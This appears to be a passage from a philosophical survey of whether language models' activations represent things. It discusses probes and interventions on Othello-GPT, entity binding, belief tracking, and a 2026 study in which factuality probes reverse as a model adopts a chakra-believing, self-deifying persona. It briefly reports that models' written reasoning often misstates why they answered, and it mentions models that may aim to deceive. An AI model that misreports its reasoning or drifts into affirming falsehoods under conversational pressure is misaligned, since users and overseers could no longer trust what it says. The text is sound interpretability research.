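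They are less confident about models trained only to predict text, but think this training may sometimes be enough. For example, a model trained to predict legal moves in a board game may develop states that track the positions of the pieces, because these help it predict the next move. Adding cameras or a robot body is neither necessary nor sufficient for reference. A model that receives images may track only patterns of pixels, and a language model that sends commands to a robot doesn't gain any new ability to refer just because the robot moves. That would change if training selected the model's internal states for helping the robot act successfully.

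On this account, internal states have content before outputs do, and outputs get their meaning from the states that help produce them. The content of those states depends on how the states came about, so it isn't intrinsic to them.

One objection to the indirect link through text is that people often write about things that are absent, past, false or fictional, so the presence of a word is a poor guide to the presence of what it names (Williams 2025, *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*). Coelho Mollo and Millière can answer that people also learn about quarks and ancient cities from books, although they concede that a model's complete dependence on other people's reports is a substantial difference. This answer is reasonable, since a word can carry information about a thing without occurring near it. Cojocariu (2026), in *How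 Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, agrees that the relevant relation is between a representation and its referent, but holds that the problem remains unsolved.

### Maps inside the network

Williams explores another way a model trained only on text might represent the world. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagined an octopus that taps an underwater cable between two islands, learns the patterns in the islanders' messages and begins to impersonate one of them. It can reply sensibly to a message about coconuts, but it has never encountered one. Bender and Koller concluded that a system trained only on text could not learn what the text means. Some critics have replied that a model's activations can mirror the structure of the world, as a map does.

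Williams calls this mirroring a *structural correspondence*. It exists if we can pair internal states with external things so that the relations among the states match the relations among the things. In a rat's brain, for instance, cells that respond to neighbouring places are more strongly connected, and the rat may use these connections to plan a route. Mostafa Abdou and colleagues compared language models' activations for colour words with a standard system of colour coordinates. Words for similar colours tended to produce similar activations. The match was modest but statistically significant, although the models had learned from text alone.

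Williams argues that such a match is not enough, because correspondences are easy to find. The distances between activation patterns in a frog's brain might happen to match the distances between asteroids in another galaxy, but the frog would not represent the asteroids. The system must also use the correspondence, which requires two things. First, later processing must depend on the internal relations. If someone's neurons differed in hue and the hues happened to match something outside the brain, the match wouldn't matter, because nothing in the brain responds to a neuron's hue. Second, the match must help explain why the system succeeds at its task.

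The colour study doesn't settle whether the models meet the second requirement. People use "turquoise" and "navy" in ways that reflect how the colours are related, so the activations might match the colours only because they match the statistics of the words. Those statistics might also explain everything the models do well.

What counts as success depends on the task, and Williams thinks a model's training history determines its task. Suppose Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków and hardly anyone has heard yet. A model that has not been retrained still names Warsaw, which is a success if its task is to predict what people write but a failure if its task is to answer correctly. Williams thinks a model trained only on text has the prediction task, while one fine-tuned on human ratings of its answers has the task of answering correctly. Even a model trained only on text might use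 an internal map of the real capitals. For instance, it might imitate someone with poor geography by first finding the right city and then choosing another. To test this, one could use countries such as Australia, which people may mention more often with Sydney than with its capital, and alter the model's activations to see whether its success depends more on their correspondence to real capitals or to the cities people mention most.

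The Polish example also raises a difficulty for Coelho Mollo and Millière. If the raters have not heard about Kraków, they will reward "Warsaw". Their ratings depend on what they believe, and on the truth only insofar as they believe it. So fine-tuning might select states for tracking the raters' opinions rather than the capital of Poland.

One could reply that raters who check the facts are a link to the world, and that their opinions improve the model's answers only because those opinions are mostly true. This reply is plausible for capital cities but less so for subjects on which the raters share a mistake. The case for selection is strongest when a program checks the answer, for example by running code the model has written, because the reward then depends on the fact itself and not on anyone's opinion of it.

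### Choosing the right Paris

Even if the history of "Paris" connects a model's word with a city, it doesn't explain how the model can write about the Louvre in one conversation and about Paris, Texas, in another. Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, accepts that words can inherit reference from earlier use but thinks this explains too little. Rhee proposes that people refer by means of a *referential profile*, an organised set of ways to describe a thing, distinguish it from others, draw inferences about it and correct mistakes. Two students may follow the same physics lesson in different ways, one by picturing a diagram and the other by working through the algebra. They are thinking about the same thing because their profiles overlap enough for them to correct each other.

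A language model has no memories of Paris, but its training text records some of what people have seen, said and disputed about the city. According to Rhee, training turns recurring relations in the text into numerical relations spread across many weights, and the prompt then activates some of these. Internal states therefore play a larger role than on Mandelkern and Linzen's account, because they determine which of the relations inherited from the text guide the next word. Rhee calls any resulting reference *derivative* because its source is human practice, and does not attribute human understanding to the model.

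An externalist may object that a profile can't settle reference, because Oscar and his twin could have the same profile for "water". Rhee can agree, since the profile comes from people who dealt with one liquid or the other. The proposal is best read as explaining how a model uses a word competently once something else has connected the word with the world. It also suggests an answer to the problem about Muhammad. The prompt may activate the profile of the bank's customer but not the boxer's, though perhaps only the bank's records determine which customer it is.

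### A network assembled by chance

To see how much each account depends on history, suppose that a faulty machine fills a computer's memory with random numbers that happen to match the weights of a trained language model exactly. For a model with a billion 16-bit weights, the odds are 1 in 2 to the power of 16 billion. The chance network would be a duplicate of the trained one.

This is the machine version of Davidson's Swampman, the human duplicate that lightning creates in a swamp. On all the accounts above, the network's words refer to nothing before anyone uses the network, but the accounts differ about what is missing.

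| Account | What the chance network lacks | What might supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Mandelkern and Linzen | Words acquired from a community | Conversation with speakers |
| *Making AI Intelligible* | A source for the information in its files | Training on text about real things |
| Hattiangadi and Schoubye | Intentions, which the trained network also lacks | A different kind of system |
| Coelho Mollo and Millière | Information from the world, and selection for carrying it | Fine-tuning for accurate answers |
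| Williams | A task that its internal maps help it to perform | A history of feedback or successful use |
| Rhee | Profiles inherited from human practice | Training on human language |

Mandelkern and Linzen's account has an odd consequence for conversation. Suppose someone asks the chance network whether Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete, and it outputs "No, Gödel did." The network got the name "Peano" from a user whose use of it goes back to Peano, much as Luke got the name from an article. But nobody gave it the name "Gödel", so it might be able to refer to Peano but not to Gödel until the user writes "Gödel" in the next message. One could avoid this result by saying that a system joins the whole community as soon as it starts talking, but the network's first use of "Gödel" would still have no causal connection with Gödel.

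According to Landau and Keren, the philosopher Nicholas Shea accepts that Swampman's states have no settled content at first. But he thinks they can acquire content once Swampman interacts with his surroundings, learns from feedback and settles into successful patterns of behaviour. On this view, content requires some history of success, but not evolution.

Swampman starts learning as soon as he leaves the swamp, whereas talking to a language model doesn't ordinarily change its weights. Someone could fine-tune the chance network, which would give it a history of feedback but would probably alter its weights. As Williams explains, Shea also allows a state to gain a function by helping its system persist. If the owners keep the network running because its answers about trains and capitals turn out to be right, its internal states might acquire content over time although the weights never change.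 This would be similar to slow switching, except that the network would start with no content instead of content about another planet. Similarly, a stone from a beach acquires a function without changing inside when somebody keeps using it as a paperweight. It is hard to say how many good answers the network would need to give, but a gradual change is no stranger here than in Oscar's case.

The chance network can discuss Peano for as long as anyone likes, which the ants could not have done, so it isn't just a longer version of their tracks. This ability doesn't solve the problem of English\*, though some people will insist that it makes the network's words refer from the start. By hypothesis, training on English and training on English\* would both produce the network's weights, so nothing inside it makes its words English rather than English\*. Its defenders could say that it has whatever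 narrow content the two trained networks share, but that would not make its first use of "bat" about bats.

A network's history also explains why its answer is right, which its weights alone do not. Suppose a traveller asks each network how to get from Jackson Heights to New York University. Both give the same correct directions: take the F train from Roosevelt Avenue to West 4th Street. The same weights and activations explain every word of both answers. But the trained network's answer is right because people who knew the trains wrote about them and developers trained the network on that writing, while the other network's answer is right by luck. If the traveller knew how each network came about, but not that their weights matched, she would have reason to trust only the trained one.

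## Do activations cause outputs because of what they represent?

When the trained network and the chance network give the traveller the same directions, the same activations produce both answers. Most of these activations probably have little to do with trains. Researchers use probes and interventions to find the ones that matter. A *probe* is a simple classifier trained to read a property from a network's activations. In an *intervention*, researchers change the activations while the network runs and see how its output changes.

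### What a probe finds

Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, illustrates probing with a network that translates between English and French. To test whether its first layer carries information about the input's language, we run many sentences through the network, record the first layer's activations and label each record "English" or "French". We then train a probe to predict the label from the activations, using some of the records, and test it on the rest. The probe receives only the activations, so if it classifies the new records correctly, the activations must differ systematically between the two languages.

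Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, measures this information with a standard formula. If Z is the property and h the activations, then

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

Here H(Z) is the uncertainty about the language before looking at the activations, and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty that remains after. If the two languages are equally likely, H(Z) is one bit. A probe that always assigns probability 0.9 to the correct language has an average loss of about 0.15 bits. The remaining uncertainty can't be greater than that, so the activations carry at least 0.85 bits about the language. A failed probe is much weaker evidence that the activations lack this information, because a better probe might find it.

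Even a very successful probe doesn't show that the network uses the information the probe finds. The probe may be able to extract information that the network can't. Yetman compares this to being stuck on a scavenger hunt, where someone else's ability to follow the clues doesn't mean that you can. Researchers usually keep their probes small for this reason. *Use and usability* (2026) also points out that a state in one part of a system has no role in producing behaviour if it can't influence the other parts. Activations also correlate with many things that have no bearing on the answer, such as the load on the server.

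According to *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a probe's score depends on the type of probe and the examples used to train it, as well as on the network under study.

### Information, use and error

Harding proposes that a pattern of activations represents a property if the pattern carries information about the property, the system uses this information to perform its task, and the pattern could in principle misrepresent the property. Harding offers these conditions as building blocks for a theory of representation, not as a strict definition.

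To test whether a model uses information about a property, we reduce that information, leave everything else as it was, and see whether the output gets worse in the way we should expect. Suppose a model continues "The man with the children" by giving "is" a probability of 99 per cent and "are" 1 per cent. If we remove the information that the subject is singular, the model should give each verb about 50 per cent. If it gives "was" 99 per cent instead, we have changed the output, but we haven't shown that the model was using the information we removed.

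It is hard to edit the information about one property without changing anything else, because the same activations carry information about many properties. Removing the information that "man" is singular may also damage the information about which noun goes with the verb. The model would then choose less reliably between "is" and "are", but for a different reason. Harding proposes training more probes for the other properties that might matter, and checking that the edit hardly changes their outputs.

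We can test the condition about error separately. A model might reject "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical because it has classified "waltzes" as a verb. To check, we edit the activations until the probes classify the word as a noun. If the model then accepts the sentence, the original state misrepresented the word.

Yetman accepts conditions much like the first two but drops the third, that a representation can be wrong. Whether a representation is correct doesn't by itself explain success or failure. Someone whose map of Toronto shows only the highways correctly can still get around by highway, and someone who misreads an accurate map will get lost. But Harding requires only that error be possible. If dogs and sometimes dimly lit horses trigger a state, it is harder to say why the state represents dogs and not dogs-or-dimly-lit-horses without that condition.

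### A network that learned Othello

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) used probes and interventions on a small network that had learned the board game Othello from lists of moves. Two players, one black and one white, take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. A disc may change colour several times during a game, but the lists of moves don't include these changes.

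The network, Othello-GPT, had eight layers and a vocabulary of 60 "words", one for each square except the four in the centre, which are full at the start. Nobody gave it the rules or any information about the shape of the board. Li and colleagues trained one version on championship games, from a collection of about 140,000, and another on 20 million games that a program generated by choosing legal moves at random. On new games, the championship version's top-ranked move was illegal 5.17 per cent of the time, compared with 0.01 per cent for the random-game version and 93.29 per cent for an untrained network.

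The network could not have just memorised the games. Li and colleagues trained it again on 20 million games, none of which began with C5, one of the four possible opening moves. This removed a quarter of all possible games, but the network still chose an illegal move only 0.02 per cent of the time on the full range of games. Yetman takes this as strong evidence that the network isn't looking up stored answers. He adds that we can't tell from good performance what a system does instead. A driver who reaches a school by an unfamiliar route may have a map, or may just have turned right at every corner.

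Li and colleagues therefore trained probes to classify each square as empty, black or white. They first used *linear* probes, which only compute a weighted sum of the activations for each answer and output the answer with the highest sum. These misclassified at least 20 per cent of squares in every layer. Slightly more complex probes, themselves small networks, misclassified only 1.7 per cent in the best layer. The same kind of probe misclassified about 26 per cent on an untrained network, so the probe's own computation does not explain the low error rate.

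Li and colleagues then intervened by giving the network part of a game, choosing one square and adjusting the activations step by step until the probe's output for that square changed to a different colour. They did this in the middle layers and again in each later layer, because information from before the edit would otherwise have returned. In one example, the original colour partly returned in the layer after the first edit, but it stopped returning after further edits.

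They compared the network's predictions with the moves that would be legal on the altered board. If there were eight legal moves, for example, they took the network's top eight predictions and counted both the illegal moves among them and the legal moves that were missing. Over 1,000 positions, the edit reduced the average from 2.68 errors to 0.12. In another 1,000 cases, no legal game could reach the altered board, and the edit reduced the average from 2.59 errors to 0.06.

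These results meet Harding's first two conditions fairly well. The edits also show how an error could arise, since the network chose moves that were legal on the altered board but might be illegal in the actual game. Harding's test for misrepresentation would instead involve taking positions where the network makes an illegal move without any edits, correcting any squares that the probe reads wrongly, and checking whether the moves become legal.

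### Mine and theirs

The linear probes did badly because Li and colleagues had trained them to detect the wrong property. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) trained linear probes to detect whether a disc belonged to the player whose turn it was or to the opponent. These probes classified up to 99.6 per cent of squares correctly, compared with only 75 per cent for linear probes trained to distinguish black from white.

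A disc is black if it is "mine" and Black is to move, or if it is "theirs" and White is to move. No weighted sum of whose disc it is and whose turn it is gives the right colour in all four cases. The more complex probes could combine these two facts in other ways, which explains why they could recover the colours.

This example shows how the code works. At the start, Black has discs on D4 and E5, and White has discs on D5 and E4. Black plays C5, which traps D5 and turns it black. White answers with E6, which traps E5 and turns it white. The table tracks three squares.

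| Square | After C5, White to move | After E6, Black to move |
|---|---|---|
| D4 | black, coded "theirs" | black, coded "mine" |
| E4 | white, coded "mine" | white, coded "theirs" |
| E5 | black, coded "theirs" | white, coded "theirs" |

The code for the disc on D4 changes because the turn has passed to the other player, although nothing happens to the disc itself. The disc on E5 changes colour, but its code stays the same.

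Perry's belief states work the same way. Hume and Heimson think the same words about different people, just as "theirs" on E5 stands first for black and then for white. Someone who believes all along that a meeting starts at noon has to switch at noon from thinking "it will begin" to "it is beginning", just as the code for D4 has to change while the disc stays black. The code also seems to suit the task, because the player to move has to trap the opponent's discs, whatever their colour.

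When Hume and Heimson think "I", something outside their shared belief state settles whom each thought is about. The network, by contrast, can work out whose turn it is from the number of moves in its prompt, and all its duplicates with the same prompt will get the same answer. So the network example shows that what one part of an internal state stands for may depend on another part, but not that it depends on anything in the network's surroundings.

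The new description also made the edits simpler. To turn an opponent's disc into one of the player's own, Nanda and colleagues added a fixed list of numbers to the activations in each layer, with no step-by-step adjustment. This left 0.10 errors per position, compared with 2.72 without the edit. Erasing a disc left 0.02 errors per position.

However, the network uses more than the board. From about the middle of the game, its predictions were often correct in an earlier layer than the one where the probes could first read the whole board. Late in the game, few squares are empty and many of them are legal moves, so the network may have a shortcut. Editing the board still worked in those positions, reducing the errors from 1.988 to 0.112. Both routes may affect the output, and intervening on one doesn't measure how much the other contributes.

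Othello-GPT is tiny by current standards and was built for one game. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) used new probing methods to extend the test to several other language models, some already trained on ordinary text, and concluded that they also learn the layout of the board.

### Who lives where, and who saw what

Ordinary language rarely describes a situation as exactly as a game board does, but some prompts come close. Jiahai Feng and Jacob Steinhardt studied prompts of this kind in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (2023). In one example, Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand. To output Bob's city correctly, a model has to keep track of which country goes with which name, as well as the names and countries themselves.

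Feng and Steinhardt found that the models tracked who lived where with something like matching tags. The activations for "Alice" and "France" shared one tag, and those for "Bob" and "Thailand" shared another. The researchers estimated the difference between the two tags by averaging over many prompts. They then added it to one country's activations and subtracted it from the other's. This swapped the countries' tags, and the model answered as if Alice lived in Thailand. Swapping the names' tags instead had the same effect. Swapping both pairs restored the original answers, as expected if the model links names to countries by matching their tags.

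The tags indicate only which name goes with which country. They don't describe the people named, so they would work equally well for any two people called Alice and Bob. Stich could easily count them as syntax.

With the tags, probes can read off whole statements. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* explains that an ordinary probe detects a single feature or needs separate training for every statement. In later work, Feng and colleagues used one probe for names and others for attributes such as countries and jobs, then used the tags to match names with attributes. In some cases, the statements they recovered from the activations still matched the prompt when the model's answer didn't, for instance because the prompt contained a misleading instruction.

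In *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025), Nikhil Prakash and colleagues looked for a similar mechanism in Llama-3-70B-Instruct, using stories about what people believe. In a typical story, Bob fills a bottle with beer and Carla fills a cup with coffee, and they may or may not be able to see each other. The researchers asked the model what each character believed was in each container. If Carla couldn't see Bob, she shouldn't have any belief about what was in his bottle.

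Researchers ran the model on pairs of stories, copied selected activations from one run into the other and checked whether the answer changed as a proposed algorithm predicted. Their results suggest that the model tags characters, containers and drinks by their order in the story. To answer a question, it uses the tags to find the right drink and then retrieves the word for it. If the story says that Carla can see Bob, the model computes another tag linking the two characters, which lets it use what Bob did to answer a question about Carla.

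These are good examples of Harding's second condition, because the edits produced specific new answers rather than just making the model worse. But the stories were all short and similar, with two characters who change the contents of containers, so the same model may do something else in a long conversation. Bob is also fictional, so the tags aren't about a real man with a bottle of beer.

### Moving a state into another model

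If activations cause outputs because of what they represent, moving a state from one model to another might produce the same effect. Cárdenas Piepereit (2026) tried this in *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*. He trained a small network to convert one model's activations into another's. For three pairs of models, he took 20 questions that weren't in the converter's training data and checked whether each converted state was closer to the second model's own state for the same question than to its states for the other 19. This was true for 45 to 50 per cent of questions, compared with the 5 per cent expected from guessing.

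He then put the converted state for a question into the second model, whose only prompt was "Answer:", and let it write up to 25 tokens. He counted a trial as a success if the second model's own activations for this text were closer to the original question than to any of the other 19 questions. In one pair, from a small Qwen model to Phi-3-mini, this happened in 7 of 30 trials. It never happened when he put in the state for an unrelated question as a control. No trials succeeded in either pair where Mistral-7B received the state.

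Even the successful outputs strayed from the original question. When the question asked for the square of 9, Phi-3-mini wrote about the area of a triangle. A question about the number of wheels on a bicycle led to text about how many legs animals have. Cárdenas Piepereit concludes that he moved a *vehicle*, the thing that carries a content, and not the content itself. His examples suggest that the question was lost, though its subject matter sometimes survived in a vague form.

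The evidence is also weak. The 30 trials repeated ten questions three times each, so they are not 30 independent tests, and the positive result was barely statistically significant after correction for the number of pairs. AI agents wrote and ran the experimental code, did the statistics and drafted the paper. Cárdenas Piepereit directed and reviewed their work, and released his data, so others can check it.

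The study gives a reason for caution about using similarity between models as evidence of what they represent. Some researchers have found that large models organise their activations in increasingly similar ways, and have suggested that the models are converging on the structure of reality. Landau and Keren object that similarity between two models doesn't settle what either represents. They also cite a 2026 study by Gröger and colleagues, in which much of the similarity disappeared after a correction for chance matches, which become more common as models grow. Mistral's states matched the other models' states about as well as any, but had no detectable effect when the match was used.

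### How interventions can mislead

Editing a network may put it in a state that no prompt would have produced, and what it does then may reveal little about how it normally works. In an extreme case, Cárdenas Piepereit replaced the activations for the first token in a prompt, and generation broke down completely because that token has very large activations that hardly depend on which word it is. The breakdown was therefore not evidence that those activations represented the question.

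The Othello edits are less open to this worry because their effects were specific. A damaged network might well predict illegal moves, but it would be surprising if it predicted almost exactly the moves that are legal on a different board. An edit that has no effect is harder to interpret, because the network may still use the state that was edited. Nanda and colleagues found that the predictions changed only when they edited enough layers, perhaps because later layers still had access to the old information or reversed the edit.

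Another danger is that the researcher's method of translating the activations, rather than the network itself, produces the apparent representation. In *causal abstraction*, researchers propose an algorithm and map the network's activations to the algorithm's steps. They say that the network carries out the algorithm if changing the activations always affects the output as changing the corresponding step would. The claim is interesting only if the mapping is fairly simple. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) point out in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* that if any function of the activations can count as a model of the world, every network has one.

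In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025), Denis Sutter and colleagues proved, under assumptions they consider reasonable, that any network can be matched to any algorithm if there is no limit on the mapping between them. They also trained very flexible mappings on language models with random weights. Such models can't do the task they were tested on, which was to complete sentences in which one person gives something to another. The mappings still matched the models to an algorithm for the task, and interventions came out as predicted 100 per cent of the time.

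One response is to allow only linear mappings, but it isn't clear that natural or trained systems use only linear codes. Nanda and colleagues imagine a network that computes gravitational forces and contains the square of the distance between two objects. We could call this a non-linear code for distance or a linear code for the square of the distance, which is the quantity used in Newton's law. Harding suggests the better standard of using only probes that could plausibly stand in for how the rest of the network reads the activations. Linear probes often qualify, but nobody has a complete account of which others do.

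The Othello results meet that standard. Even the non-linear probes of 2022 were small, and Li and colleagues trained them to predict the board state from the model's activations, not to make the edits succeed. The edits could therefore have failed, whereas Sutter's mappings were trained to pass the test used to evaluate them.

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg add the condition that a network has learned a model of the world only if a simple function could not already extract that model from the input. By this test, Othello-GPT did not really learn which squares are empty, since a square is empty if nobody has named it yet, and a linear probe could read this with 98.9 per cent accuracy partway through the first layer. The same reasoning does not apply to whose disc is on a square, because each move can change that.

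### A board, a record or a string

We already know that Othello-GPT's moves have an internal cause. The experiments help with the part of Kim's argument that he found difficult, explaining why such a cause should be more than physiology. Changing the code for a single square affects whichever moves depend on that square, in any position. This makes the code much more like the cook's belief about the knob than like the last nerve signal before her wrist turns.

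But Stich could describe the results equally well, using formulas such as "E5: theirs" and "E5: mine", without saying what E5 is.

Suppose players in another country record their games exactly as we do, but white moves first. As with English and English\*, the same lists of moves would produce the same weights in both countries. Researchers there would swap the probe's "black" and "white" labels, and all their edits would work. So nothing in the network makes its states about black discs rather than white ones. The code "mine" avoids this problem only because it doesn't mention a colour.

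We can also ask whether the states are about discs at all. Whether E5 holds an opponent's disc depends entirely on the list of moves so far. So for every fact about a square that a state seems to represent, there is a complicated fact about the record of the game, or about a string of tokens, that holds in exactly the same cases. If an edit should make the network choose F4, it should do so whether the state is about the board or the string, so we can't use the intervention to find out which it is about.

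The network still output the right moves for some of the altered boards that could not have come from any legal record. This is a good reason to think that it has a separate code for each square, rather than one code for each whole record. It isn't a reason to think that the codes represent squares on a physical board, because each code could still stand for a fact about strings, even if no string has all those facts at once.

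Harding and Yetman both leave open whether language models represent only text or also the wider world. Harding stipulates the task that the system performs, and notes that all the properties in the examples can be described as properties of language. To settle the question, we would need an account of reference based on a network's history, such as the view that a state refers to a thing only if it was selected for carrying information about it.

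So an activation's being about a board doesn't add to its effect on the output. As in Fodor and Burge's dispute over causal powers, the wider content might instead explain the network's success, since its moves are legal because its codes match the positions in the games. In the championship version's games, people played with real discs, while the other version's positions were in a program's memory. If players had happened to play the same 20 million games as the program in tournaments, a network trained in the same way on their records would have had codes that matched positions of real discs, but no edit to its activations could have revealed the difference.

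## Does a pattern of activations keep its content when the conversation changes?

Othello-GPT's code for "mine" and "theirs" works the same way from the opening to the endgame. But a conversation with a language model can change much more than a game of Othello does. It can start with a question about chakras and end with the model claiming to be a god. A pattern of activations might represent one thing early in such a conversation and something else later. This would differ from Oscar's case because the conversation is part of the prompt, so one part of a core state would be getting its content from the rest of that state.

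### A log of thoughts

The possibility matters most to people who hope to read a model's beliefs from its activations. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers sets the ambitious goal of finding a system's *propositional attitudes*, which are states such as believing or wanting that something is so. This takes more than finding out which concepts are active, because if the concepts of killing and of humans are both active, the system may be representing that it should kill humans or that it shouldn't. It also takes more than finding the whole proposition. A system that represents that lenders often refuse loans to a certain group may have this as a belief or as a goal.

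Chalmers calls the long-term aim *thought logging*. A thought logger would use the facts about a system's computation, and any relevant facts about its environment, to list the system's attitudes from moment to moment. For a chess program, it might list the goal of winning, then the judgement, with 80 per cent confidence, that a certain queen move will win, then the goal of making that move. Attitudes can also be inactive, Chalmers says, like a sleeper's belief that Paris is the capital of France. He suggests that a network holds its inactive attitudes in its weights and its active ones in its activations.

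No existing method comes close to settling whether a pattern of activations keeps its content when the conversation changes. In *causal tracing*, for example, researchers find the activations that matter most when a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in". They can then retrain that part of the model so that it answers "Rome". The result is only partly what we would expect from a change of belief. The edited model also advises people to fly to Rome to see the tower, but it does not complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower". It is easier to read the reasoning that a model writes out, but that reasoning often misstates why the model gave its answer.

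### What counts as a belief

To detect beliefs, researchers mostly use probes trained to tell true statements from false ones. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell's probes were highly accurate on their own test statements, such as "Paris is the capital of France", but their data contained no negations. When Levinstein and Herrmann added statements like "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on one set of common facts fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent, even when the probes had been trained on other negated sentences. Collin Burns and colleagues developed a method that needs no labels and looks for a direction that classifies a statement and its negation consistently, but it also proved fragile.

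Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, explain why such failures are to be expected. Researchers can only train a probe on statements whose truth is settled, and on those statements truth coincides with many other properties, such as being easy to verify online or being what most Westerners believe. A high score doesn't show which of these the probe has found. They propose four standards, each of which a representation can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

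- *Accuracy*: it is mostly right about things the model should know.
- *Coherence*: it respects logic and ignores wording. For instance, it treats "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup" alike.
- *Uniformity*: the same method of decoding works for cities, numbers and every other subject.
- *Use*: the model relies on it in producing its output, as a believer relies on beliefs.

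To test whether a model uses the activations for "umbrellas help keep people dry", we might edit them so that they register as false and see whether the model stops recommending an umbrella in the rain. This is harder than testing a code for singular and plural. True beliefs help a model whether it aims to inform or deceive, so we can't predict the effect of an edit unless we know what the model is trying to do.

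Herrmann and Levinstein left open how stable a model's beliefs must remain during a conversation, because nobody had yet tried hard to measure their stability with probes.

### Opposite day

In January 2026, Lampinen, Li and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported such measurements in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*. They mainly studied Gemma 3 27B, a model with 27 billion weights. They had a language model write yes/no questions and rewrite each one to reverse the correct answer, so that "yes" and "no" were right equally often. They then checked the questions by hand. Some questions were generic, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, and others concerned the topic of a particular conversation.

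They gave Gemma each question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", and recorded the activations for the answer itself. This let them examine how the model represents an answer that it would never have chosen. They then fitted a logistic regression, a simple linear probe, to separate correct from incorrect answers to the generic questions. If φ is the probe's score for an answer, with higher scores meaning "more factual", their measure of success is

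margin = sum over all questions of [φ(correct answer) − φ(incorrect answer)]

The next table uses invented scores for two questions whose correct answer is "no".

| Question | "No" before | "Yes" before | Difference | "No" after | "Yes" after | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can crystals cure a fever? | 3 | −2 | 5 | −2 | 3 | −5 |
| Do chakras show up on X-rays? | 2 | −1 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
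| Margin | | | **8** | | | **−4** |

The margin becomes negative because the scores for the first question have swapped, although the probe still ranks the answers to the second question correctly. If the conversation had lowered all the scores by the same amount, the margin would not have changed.

Lampinen and colleagues began with a prompt in which the user announces that it is opposite day and the model then gives two wrong answers, such as that the Fortune 500 companies are all based in Antarctica. They tested a probe for factual answers on generic questions held out of its training. Without any earlier conversation, the probe cleanly separated correct from incorrect answers. After the opposite-day exchange, it scored the incorrect answers as more factual. A probe for ethical answers reversed in the same way, and so did probes on another model, Qwen3 14B.

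This is weak evidence that the model's representation of the facts had changed, because the probe may have been detecting the answer the model was supposed to give. That answer is usually true, but not under the opposite-day prompt. So Lampinen and colleagues trained a new probe on questions with and without the prompt, always labelling answers by whether they were factually true. They used this more robust probe in their main experiments.

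### Chakras and consciousness

They then placed whole conversations before the questions. In one, which earlier researchers had published, a user talks to a model about whether it is conscious. In another, a model explains the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god. The sturdier probe's margin stayed roughly the same throughout for generic questions, but became negative for questions about the conversation's topic. This reversal appeared about a third of the way through the network, in the earliest layers where the probe could detect factuality, and persisted in later layers.

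Gemma's own answers changed in much the same way. The table gives the percentage it answered correctly.

| Questions | No conversation | Opposite day | After consciousness | After chakras |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0 | 11.8 | 95.0 | 95.0 |
| What the model is | 90.0 | 26.7 | 86.7 | 63.3 |
| Consciousness | 86.4 | 45.5 | 36.4 | – |
| Chakras | 77.8 | – | – | 0 |

The figures for consciousness depend on counting "no" as the correct answer to questions such as "Do you experience qualia?" (roughly, "Do you have conscious experiences?"). Some philosophers would dispute that answer. The chakra questions are less open to this objection.

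Gemma had written neither conversation. Lampinen and colleagues replayed both as if it had, and they found a similar reversal when they held the consciousness conversation with Gemma itself. The similarity is not very surprising because, rounding aside, a network's activations for a given text don't depend on who wrote it. But the replays also show that the reversal doesn't depend on the conversation being one that Gemma would have written.

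Stories had much less effect. After the user asked for and received a science fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun, the model's representations of questions on that topic hardly changed. A story about a conscious language model that shared Gemma's name had somewhat more effect, but still far less than the conversations.

In another test, two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, and the probe's readings swung back and forth as the two sides took turns. At the end of the chakra conversation, a user asked the model to review its answers. The model criticised them, and the reversal partly disappeared. Lampinen and colleagues conclude that the model is playing a role and that its knowledge has not fundamentally changed. However, they tested only a few conversations. The effect was also weaker in a 12-billion-weight Gemma and nearly absent in a 4-billion-weight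 one, which may be worse at following a long conversation.

All these readings come from activations for an answer that is already in the prompt, so they can't show whether the representation helped cause that answer. To study causes, Lampinen and colleagues fitted a separate probe to the activations just before the answer and pushed them in the direction that predicts "yes". With no conversation before the question, the push made "yes" more likely, as expected. After the chakra conversation, the same push made "no" more likely. But at the end of the consciousness conversation, it had much the same effect as with no conversation, so a successful test in one long conversation doesn't guarantee the same result in another.

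The sturdier probe fails Herrmann and Levinstein's uniformity standard. They count a model as using two codes if it stores truth along a single line but reverses the direction for some subjects. After the chakra conversation, the same line separated the generic answers in one direction and the answers about chakras in the other.

### What was the probe measuring?

One explanation is that the direction's content changed from "factual" to something else when the questions turned to chakras. Another is that it always meant something like "the answer that fits here". A third is that it always represents what the current speaker holds true, so its reading changes when the model takes on a new persona. Its meaning would then be constant in the way that the meaning of "I" is, with the conversation determining who the speaker is.

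We could separate these explanations by giving the model personas who don't always say what they believe. The following table shows which answer to "Can crystals cure a fever?" the direction should favour in each case. The true answer is "no".

| Persona | Says | If the direction marks truth | If it marks the fitting answer | If it marks the persona's belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A sincere crystal healer | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
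| A fraud who knows crystals are useless | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| A believer who lies to keep his crystals for himself | No | No | No | Yes |

If the direction changes its content from one conversation to another, no single column will be right throughout.

Like the fraud, a speaker on opposite day knows the facts and says the reverse. The sturdier probe scores the true answer higher on opposite day, because Lampinen and colleagues trained it to, but it scores the false answer higher when the model seems to be a sincere believer in chakras. This is the pattern in the last column, which partly supports the persona explanation.

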